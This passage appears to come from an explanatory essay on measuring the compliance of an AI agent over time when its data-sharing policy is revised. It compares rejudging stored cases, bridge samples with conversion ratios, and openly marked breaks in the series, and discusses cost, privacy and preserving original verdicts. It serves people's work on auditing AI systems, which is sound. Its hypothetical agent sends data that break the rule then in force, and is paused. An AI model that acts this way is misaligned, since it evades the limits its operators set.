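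Totals for part of the company have a milder form of this problem. Suppose marketing caused 20 of the 60 flags, including all 15 for sends that version 4 now permits. Marketing's own ratio is 5/20, or 0.25, and the ratio for everyone else is 1. Applying the company-wide ratio of 0.75 to marketing gives 15 flags instead of 5. CDC warns against this in the death statistics, where a national ratio may not suit a particular age group, sex or race.

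A ratio also needs an old count to multiply. ICD-10, for example, introduced a code for certain lung diseases that had no counterpart in ICD-9. Similarly, if a new version of the policy is the first to cover forged court orders, there is no earlier count to convert. A ratio also can't make a series comparable if the new judge has stopped separating good cases from bad ones.

### Breaking the series openly

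The company can also end one series and start another at the date of the revision. It marks the break on the chart, names the version on each side and doesn't compare results across it. This takes no extra judging and leaves every old verdict unchanged. A marked break in July would have prevented anyone from presenting the drop from 60 flags to 42 as a real improvement.

If the company starts a new series with each version, it loses the trend across versions. With a new version every three months, each series covers only 3,000 actions. The only sign of worsening left in the third quarter would be the rise between July and August, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The company should decide whether to break the series before anyone sees the new results, just as it should when declaring that two versions are the same rule, and it should keep the old series on the chart.

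Marking a break in the series works well alongside a bridge sample. CDC tells readers that the revision broke the series and also publishes the ratios. Readers can then use the converted figures or choose not to compare figures from before and after the revision.

### Cost, privacy and past findings

| | Rejudge the stored cases | Bridge sample and ratio | Marked break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging at each revision | Every case so far | About 1,000 cases, twice | None |
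| Personal data needed | Full cases for the whole series | Full cases for the sample, until the judging is done | None beyond the ordinary log |
| Usable after the company deletes old cases | No | Yes, if the company ran the bridge first | Yes |
| Gives single verdicts under the new rule | Yes, where the record allows | No | No |
| Main danger | New verdicts replace old findings | An outdated or misapplied ratio | A lost trend |

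The longer the audit runs, the wider the gap in the number of judgments each method needs. With three revisions in the first year, rejudging the whole archive each time takes 18,000 judgments, while three bridge samples take 6,000. If revisions continue at this pace for five years, the totals are 570,000 and 38,000. However, converting across several revisions means multiplying the ratios, which compounds their errors. If each ratio has a relative error of about 7.5%, the product of three has an error of about 13%.

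Privacy limits rejudging more than it limits the other two. To rejudge an email, the company has to keep it, which in this example means storing the customer data that the rule is supposed to protect. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with legal principles of data minimization, such as those in the EU's data protection law. They mention redaction, encryption and selective recording as possible solutions, but they don't establish which of these would keep the records good enough for an audit. Redaction can easily remove information needed to apply a later rule. If the recipients' names were blacked out in a log, a judge couldn't tell whether an email broke version 4. A hash of an email can prove which email the original judge read, but a new judge can't assess the email from its hash.

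Deletion also sets a deadline for rejudging old cases. If the company deletes the content of its cases after six months, by October it can no longer rejudge anything from January to March. It could have kept a conversion ratio indefinitely, because the ratio's two counts contain no personal data. The company therefore has to build the bridge when it revises the rules, while the cases still exist.

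Rejudging can also corrupt the record of what people found at the time. Under version 4, the March send to the analytics firm passes. If the company replaced the old verdict with the new one, its log would show that the agent had complied when it had broken the rule then in force, and whoever paused the agent would seem to have acted without cause. It would be worse if the company returned to version 1 next year and rejudged the fourth quarter, because 36 sends that the policy had allowed would appear as violations. The company should therefore record each new verdict as a separate entry next to the original, with its own date, rule version and judge. A new verdict can show that the original was a mistake only if it was reached under the old policy.

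The company's best choice depends on what it wants to know. To show whether an agent complied in March, it needs the original verdict and the version in force, and should use none of the three methods. To find repeat offenders, it should link versions 1 and 2 under one identifier, which requires no new judging if its judge treats the two wordings alike. For trends in the total, a bridge sample at each real change of rule is usually the most efficient method, with a marked break beside the converted figures. Rejudging is worth the effort when someone has to make a new decision about a particular case, such as whether to lift a pause imposed on an agent for sending data to the analytics firm. If next year's version depends on something the log never recorded, such as whether the customer consented, the company has to start a new series and begin recording consent.
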